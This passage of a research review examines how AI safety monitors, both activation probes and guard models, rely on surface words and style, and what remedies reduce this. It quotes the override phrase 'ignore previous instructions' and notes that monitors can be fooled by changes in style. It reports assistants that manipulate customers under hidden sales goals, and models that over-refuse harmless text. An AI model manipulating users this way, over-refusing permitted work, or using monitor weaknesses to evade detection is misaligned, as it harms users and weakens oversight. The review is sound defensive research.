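On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the two changes together raised AUROC from 97.40% to 98.21% and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%. The paper describes the 35.55% gain as relative to the baseline, but its 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC is a difference in percentage points, so the 35.55% may be too. Log-space AUROC measures performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with equal weight for each tenfold range. The table shows how much each change contributed.

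| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| SWiM with SegVar | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Top-K | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Top-K with SegVar | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Top-K accounts for most of the improvement. Both methods smooth the scores with the same kind of running average when the probes are in use, so the gain must come from the probe's learned weights. The chosen settings also performed best in a comparison on the test sets, which may have inflated the result somewhat.

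Some evidence suggests that the new weights depend less on words. The biology score averages two test sets. In one, the harmless examples are ordinary chats. The other contains only biology conversations, so its harmful and harmless examples share a subject and much of their vocabulary. For Qwen3 8B, the published averages imply that the score rose from about 35 to 67 on the biology conversations, but only from 87 to 94 on the other set. However, favoring a few tokens doesn't always cause the failure. On Gemma, a probe with softmax pooling, which also favors the highest-scoring tokens, reached 73.1 on the biology conversations, nearly matching the new method's 74.0.

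He and colleagues also built a test of whether probes rely on keywords. They combined 64 biology terms associated with harm with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections, and kept the 448 prompts that a language model rated clearly innocent. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on this test than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method beat SWiM by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 on the ordinary tests. That is a modest reduction in reliance on words, and part of the larger gain may be because scores on this test had more room to improve.

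The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On chemistry, the two changes added 1.7 to 2.8 points of log-space AUROC, about as much as results varied between runs on Llama. Probes usually read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Reading the outputs of the layers' MLP blocks instead helped more on chemistry, adding 6.6 to 12 points. On general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the gain over SWiM was at most 1.1 points.

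He et al. acknowledge that long professional discussions still cause false alarms, because sustained technical language can raise the scores of many windows at once. Most of the probes they tested also flagged players who asked for advice on a video game about spreading a disease.

### Long texts and training data in Gemini's probes

Google's production probes had a different pooling problem. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 examples, nearly all short. They then tested the probes on much longer inputs, including harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested them on short, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

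| Probe | Trained on long texts | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | No | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Rolling windows | No | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| MultiMax | No | 0.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights. In a very long text, thousands of harmless tokens can still dilute a short attack. The rolling-windows probe takes the same kind of average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result. MultiMax uses several scoring directions, keeps the highest token score for each, and adds those scores.

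Training the attention probe on long texts reduced the share of attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Pooling over rolling windows achieved nearly the same result with short training texts. Both gains came from handling length, not from correcting lexical errors, because the probe had been missing attacks due to the code around them. On 12 ordinary classification datasets, where the training and test data were similar, the plain attention probe was among the best.

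The last column gives more direct evidence about the effect of words, and it complicates He and colleagues' explanation. MultiMax flagged the fewest harmless security questions, even though a single token can determine its score, which should make it the most vulnerable to alarming terms. It also missed 15.3% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for rolling windows, so part of its advantage may come from a stricter threshold. On long texts, which contain many more tokens that could score highly, it raised more false alarms than any other probe in the table. Kramár and colleagues caution that many of their results have wide error bars, and conclude that a probe needs both suitable pooling and varied training data to generalize broadly.

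### Letting the probe use fewer directions

Yoo and Skapars did not change the training examples but restricted their deception probe's inputs to 19 principal components. This raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. To choose the components, they took the 100 along which the training activations varied most and had a language model describe each one from the eight examples at either end of it. A language-model judge then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each component was likely to generalize. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

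Using only the components the judge kept achieved 78% of the gain possible from choosing components with labeled test data for insider-trading reports, and 25% for sandbagging. Having fewer inputs doesn't explain the gain, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets, as did the 81 components the judge left out.

Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no better transfer than using all the activations, and only one of its top five components received the judge's highest score. These results are consistent with Yoo and Skapars's interpretation that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-playing data. But they did not test whether the new probe reacts less to particular words, or remove the chosen components from the model to check that their descriptions are accurate. They also used only one model and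 one training dataset.

A developer building a monitor for harmful prompts could ask the judge to reject components whose extreme examples differ mainly in vocabulary. This would take less work than listing words, but it could also discard useful evidence.

### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

David and Fomin compared seven versions of the instruction they added after the user's message, to find out which part produces the effect. The system discards the added text after reading the probe, so the reply to the user stays the same. The method adds little computation because the main instructions are only 29 tokens long and the model has already processed the message.

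The table shows the average change, in points, across nine datasets of malicious prompts. Each dataset was left out of training when the probe was tested on it.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | Gemma 4 12B, AUROC | Llama, detection at 1% FPR | Gemma, detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
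| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

An unrelated fact about the ocean barely changed AUROC on Llama. Meaningless labels did nearly as well as real ones by AUROC, but they made Llama's probe worse at a strict threshold, so an operator who can tolerate few false alarms should name the real classes. Qwen3.5 9B's probe, which was already strong, gained 4 to 5 points of detection from any of the three instructions.

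The format alone doesn't explain the benefit, since asking Llama to classify the input by length lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, while asking about grammar raised it by 2.0. The best instruction also depended on how the probe pooled its scores, but there was some benefit with all four pooling methods tested.

On Gemma, adding a classification instruction aligned the directions that separated malicious from harmless prompts in datasets with different kinds of attack. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.18, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.90. Training a probe on several datasets can then produce one direction that works for all of them, which should make clues specific to one dataset less useful.

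None of this shows that the probe relies less on alarming words. The harmless prompts came mainly from general chat and instruction datasets, so a probe that flagged violent words could still have done well. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. A useful next step would be to run the same comparison on XSTest, using both its safe and unsafe prompts.

### One general probe or several?

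A probe can also fail because its training data covers only one form of the behavior. Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard deception probe flagged harmless fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a company spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the spokesperson's answer correctly.

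They argue for separate probes matched to the kinds of deception an operator cares about most. To test whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance, they generated a dataset for each of 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets, but ranked among the best three on only eight. When they used labeled examples to choose, the best probe on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Six of the probes had closely correlated scores, so the 16 probes detected fewer than 16 separate things.

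Using several probes together can raise the false-positive rate. If a system flags a reply whenever any of 16 probes does, and each probe has a 1% false-positive rate with independent errors, the system will flag about 15% of honest replies. Correlated errors would reduce that figure, but the operator would still need to set the threshold for the combined system.

Researchers disagree about whether a general probe is possible. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained truthfulness probes on separate tasks and found that they usually failed on the others because each had learned a different direction. It concludes that there is no universal truth direction. But two probes can learn different directions even when a third direction would work for both tasks. Ying and colleagues found such a direction by training one probe on all their domains, so broader training data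 is worth trying before a collection of specialized probes.

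## Which methods carry over to text-based monitors?

Developers can apply all five families of remedy to a text-based monitor because they can retrain the whole model instead of fitting a readout to fixed activations. But retraining can also teach the model new shortcuts. An early version of HaloGuard, for example, learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. So far, adding harmless examples that contain the trigger words to the training data has worked better than training the monitor to discount a list of words, which tends to make it miss more harm.

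### A direct comparison on toxic tweets

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran the closest direct comparison in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic tweets, using a dataset of 86,000 tweets, about 32,000 of them toxic. Their word list covered slurs, swear words, and neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

They tried learned-mixin, which trains the monitor alongside a word-only model. In one version the word-only model counted swear words, and in the other it counted every word on the list. They also tried two data filters that don't need a word list. AFLite discards examples that simple linear classifiers get right, and DataMaps sorts examples by how confident a model is in the correct label during training. Each filter kept a third of the training data.

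| Training | Accuracy | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Learned-mixin, whole list | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |
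| DataMaps, easiest third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 60.3% |

Learned-mixin cut false alarms on swearing by about a third, but F1 on tweets with swear words fell, from 97.3 to 87.9 for the swear-word version. Swearing is real evidence of toxicity in this dataset, and the monitor had learned to discount it. The swear-word version also flagged more harmless tweets with identity terms, which may be another case of suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another. The whole-list version's increase was within the variation between runs. The effect on slurs is harder to judge, because the published rates suggest that the test set has only about 14 harmless tweets containing them.

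Keeping only the hardest third of the data reduced false alarms on identity terms without lowering accuracy, but it barely helped with swearing. The easiest third had a higher correlation between swear words and toxicity than the full dataset (0.77 against 0.67), yet the monitor trained on it raised slightly fewer false alarms. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by testing the monitor, not by the correlations left in the data.

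Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing, but their evidence concerns dialect. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. They then changed a tweet's label if annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless. This relabeled 954 of 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect and lowered the false-positive rate on that dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%. Learned-mixin lowered it to 16.1%, and training on the hardest third of the data lowered it to 13.7%. They didn't test adversarial training because earlier work had found that it improved fairness only slightly.

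This kind of relabeling doesn't carry over to lexical shortcuts. It assumes the rewritten tweet deserves the same label, but Zhou and colleagues point out that replacing an identity term can change a sentence's meaning.

RoBERTa is far smaller than current guard models, so these numbers may not apply to them. The problem with dialect has persisted since the study, at least in older monitors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the average toxicity score from toxic-bert, a widely used model, was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English. The loss of detection also appeared in a different task, detecting prompt injections.

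### Detectors that react to "ignore"

Many prompt injections tell a model to "ignore previous instructions", so a detector can learn to react to "ignore" alone. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They picked out words whose frequency rank was much higher in attacks than in harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, split equally between those containing one, two and three of these words.

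Their remedy, called Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF), finds the trigger words by questioning the detector itself:

1. Train a detector the ordinary way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and collect those it labels as attacks. A single token can't be an attack, so each of these is an error.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts that combine these tokens.
4. Add the texts to the training data and retrain from scratch.

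The table shows how several detectors performed on NotInject and on attacks from two other benchmarks.

| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard without MOF | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| InjecGuard with a standard shortcut-mitigation method | 86.7% | 65.5% |
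| InjecGuard with MOF | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The standard method and MOF reduced false alarms about equally, but only the standard method made the detector miss more attacks. Li and Liu also found that retraining from scratch worked better than fine-tuning the existing detector on the new examples. The fine-tuned detector passed only 68.1% of the NotInject sentences.

With MOF, developers don't have to guess which words the detector has learned, as they do with word lists. But it can't find a shortcut that depends on a phrase or a sentence form, because it tests tokens one at a time. The NotInject result may also be too favorable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training texts, from the same prompt and with the same one, two or three trigger words.

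*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on prompts for assistants in six domains, including travel and Python code. Each harmless prompt combined an ordinary question, a NotInject trigger word and a second harmless instruction. InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of these prompts in five of the six domains, but only 0.9% in the Python domain.

Those five results look suspicious because InjecGuard also missed at least 98% of the attacks in the same domains. The detector may have reversed the two classes, but swapped labels in the evaluation would give the same numbers. ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% to 82% of harmless prompts, which is easier to believe.

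Kholkar and Ahuja then trained a separate detector for each of three domains on examples from that domain. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless prompts in their own domains and missed almost no attacks. But they passed 79.0% of the prompts in NotInject, fewer than InjecGuard did, even though their training prompts included trigger words from NotInject. Training on examples from the intended application helps greatly in that application but less in others.

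A shortcut can also become narrower without disappearing. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested language models trained to resist prompt injections. They are not monitors, but they face the same ambiguity. On harmless text with words such as "ignore" and "override", a model trained with the StruQ defense refused about 70% of samples, whatever the subject. A model trained with SecAlign, another defense, refused 3% to 7% of general samples but 45% to 65% of those about security. The SecAlign model had apparently learned to treat trigger words as dangerous in a security context, although its training included harmless security documentation. The test had only 61 samples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

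### Do guard models built on large language models still make these errors?

The methods carry over to text-based monitors, but to very different degrees. *Safety Reconstructed* compares guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming cues, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table also gives their F1 on XSTest and their average F1 on six benchmarks, including XSTest, that mix safe and unsafe text. All results use a threshold of 50%.

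| Guard | PHTest prompts passed | F1 on XSTest | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0% | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94.8% | 88.4 | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 87.9% | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 90.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.0% | 94.6 | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.9% | 79.9 | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma scores well on PHTest because it passes nearly everything at this threshold, including harmful text. WildGuard has the best F1 on XSTest but flags almost a quarter of the PHTest prompts, so its XSTest score alone would be misleading.

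*Safety Reconstructed* also investigates the cause by revealing XSTest prompts a tenth at a time. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low score to near certainty when an alarming fragment appeared. A jump can be correct, since the visible part of a prompt may be a harmful request until the rest appears. Moving the fragment is a more informative test. In one example, changing the position of "credit card details" reversed some guards' decisions. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian also raised more false alarms on NotInject as the number of trigger words grew.

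The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, raised none there. An ordinary guard learns to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead scores how well each label explains the whole text:

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

It estimates each probability by hiding some of the words and predicting them from the rest. The text counts as unsafe if s is above zero. Training pushes s toward the correct label and also rewards the model for predicting the words accurately under that label, so the model has to account for the whole text, not just its most alarming fragment.

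Scoring text this way does not by itself prevent lexical shortcuts, since Naive Bayes does the same and relies only on words. Any advantage must come from predicting each word in context, so that "kill" is unsurprising in a safe text about a Python process. Llama Guard 3 passes more PHTest prompts with an ordinary verdict, though its average F1 is lower, so the training objective is only one influence on the results.

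Other developers train or prompt the guard to reason or explain its decisions. Arbiter, which generates arguments for both sides before deciding, takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard that doesn't reason, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a later guard, which reasons without writing it out, has a lower false-positive rate on XSTest than Arbiter. In a more controlled comparison, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) found that training a small guard on explanations as well as labels produced fewer false positives on XSTest in most cases than training on labels alone.

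Guards for images, audio and video have a related fault. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired harmless media with harmless text that used wording common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity named at the bottom of an image. They report that existing guards are substantially oversensitive to such wording.

### Giving paraphrases the same score

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, train a guard to score different wordings of a reply alike. One guard rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. The method needs no safety labels. A language model paraphrases each reply, and training minimizes

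L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the guard's probability that paraphrase i is safe and p̂ is a shared target for the set.

The choice of target matters. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean is 0.47 and the median is 0.30. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and use the direction of skew to choose a percentile as the target. Here a few high scores skew the distribution upward, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.20. If a few low scores skew it downward, the target is the 75th percentile. For a symmetric set, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

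The three targets were tested on small and large versions of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. The mean and the median made the guards consistent partly by pushing scores toward "safe", and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average. With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose in five of the six guards, by 1.6 points on average across all six. The average flip rate, which is the share of replies with at least one paraphrase labeled differently from the original, fell by about 58%.

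That 58% is hard to interpret. It gives equal weight to three flip rates, one each for replies the guard first rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe and in between. Among the confidently safe replies, flips were below 1% even before training. The rates can also change when the guard's decisions don't. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by the same number, which can't move a score across 50%. It still cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%, and it must have done so by moving replies between groups. A single flip rate over all replies would avoid this problem.

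The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Of 18 flip rates, 14 improved and four got worse. Three of those four were for replies that the guard had confidently rated safe, so restyling a harmless reply could cause more false alarms than before.

Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. The pipeline turned "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country", which a guard might reasonably score lower. The model that checked for equivalence had only 64% precision against human ratings at the similarity threshold Pinneri and Louizos adopted. Stricter filtering raised precision above 90% but rejected most genuine paraphrases.

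Because the loss uses no labels, it can also make a guard consistently wrong. If the guard scores four of five wordings of a harmful reply as safe, the target will usually be a "safe" score, and training will push the guard to score the fifth as safe too.

### When manipulation changes style

A monitor can depend on a style of writing as well as on particular words. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies customer-service assistants whose operators give them a hidden sales goal. In one example, a customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommends the refund when it has no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher and cites the customer's tight budget as a reason.

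They trained detectors to answer two questions: whether a reply that pushes an option exploits something the customer disclosed, and whether the push came from an operator's goal or arose without one (attribution). The table shows the detectors' AUROC when operators told the assistants to hide the goal in different ways.

| Style of the test replies | Exploitation, trained on overt replies | Attribution, trained on overt replies | Attribution, trained on the three other styles | Attribution, trained on the same style |
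|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.639 | 0.938 |
| Neutral adviser | 0.887 | 0.592 | 0.817 | 0.953 |
| Caring friend | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.995 |
| Plain facts | 0.906 | 0.480 | 0.798 | 0.996 |

Exploitation remained detectable in every style. Attribution accuracy fell to chance in the plain-facts style. Training on the three other styles recovered much but not all of the loss.

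The near-perfect scores in the last column may reflect a shortcut. Only the replies with a hidden goal came from assistants told to write in a given style, so a detector could separate them from the other replies by recognizing the style. The first row supports this suspicion. A detector that had learned to detect a goal under three disguises should easily detect an undisguised one, but its AUROC was only 0.639.

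A word-count baseline gave early evidence that detectors would fail on attribution when the style changed. Across the different instructions and the nine open-source assistants, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.865 on attribution, close to the 0.894 of the best fine-tuned detector that saw only the reply. On exploitation the gap was wider, at 0.689 against 0.856.

Rewording the replies also had little effect on the exploitation detector. When Jiang and colleagues paraphrased them and banned the most predictive phrases, such as "given your" and "you mentioned", AUROC fell by 0.032. The detector performed less well on new content. Leaving one of four kinds of vulnerability, such as financial strain or emotional distress, out of training lowered AUROC from 0.840 to 0.730.

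Prompting general-purpose models worked less well here than fine-tuning a detector. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged exploitation with about 62% accuracy on overt replies, while the best fine-tuned detector averaged 83% over all the goal instructions. Both prompted models are lightweight, and a stronger one might do better.

### Methods for text-based monitors

The table covers the five families and the other remedies tested on text-based monitors.

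| Method | What it changes | Result on text-based monitors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | Training objective | Little benefit on toxic comments in large comparisons | Too few environments to rule out other shortcuts |
| Group DRO or balanced groups | Weight of each example | Higher worst-group accuracy on toxic comments | No help with empty groups or unlisted words |
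| Learned-mixin | Training objective | Fewer false alarms on swearing but lower accuracy, in the test by Zhou and colleagues | Discards real evidence of harm |
| Adversarial removal | Internal features | Small improvements in fairness between dialects | A new classifier may still recover the shortcut |
| Counterfactual pairs | Training examples | Good results for HaloGuard and small judges, without a size-matched control | Marks left by the generator |
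| Harmless texts built from the detector's own trigger tokens | Training examples | Fewer false alarms and no loss of detection, as Li and Liu found | Misses shortcuts longer than one token |
| Relabeling | Labels | Fewer false alarms on dialect | Unsuitable where changing a word changes the meaning |
| Paraphrase consistency | Training objective | Fewer flips and slightly higher accuracy for Pinneri and Louizos | Can make errors consistent |
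| Scoring the whole text under each label | Training objective | No false alarms on NotInject in *Safety Reconstructed*, but 12% on PHTest | Can still learn word frequencies |
| Training on several styles | Training examples | Better attribution of hidden goals for Jiang and colleagues | The detector may learn the styles themselves |
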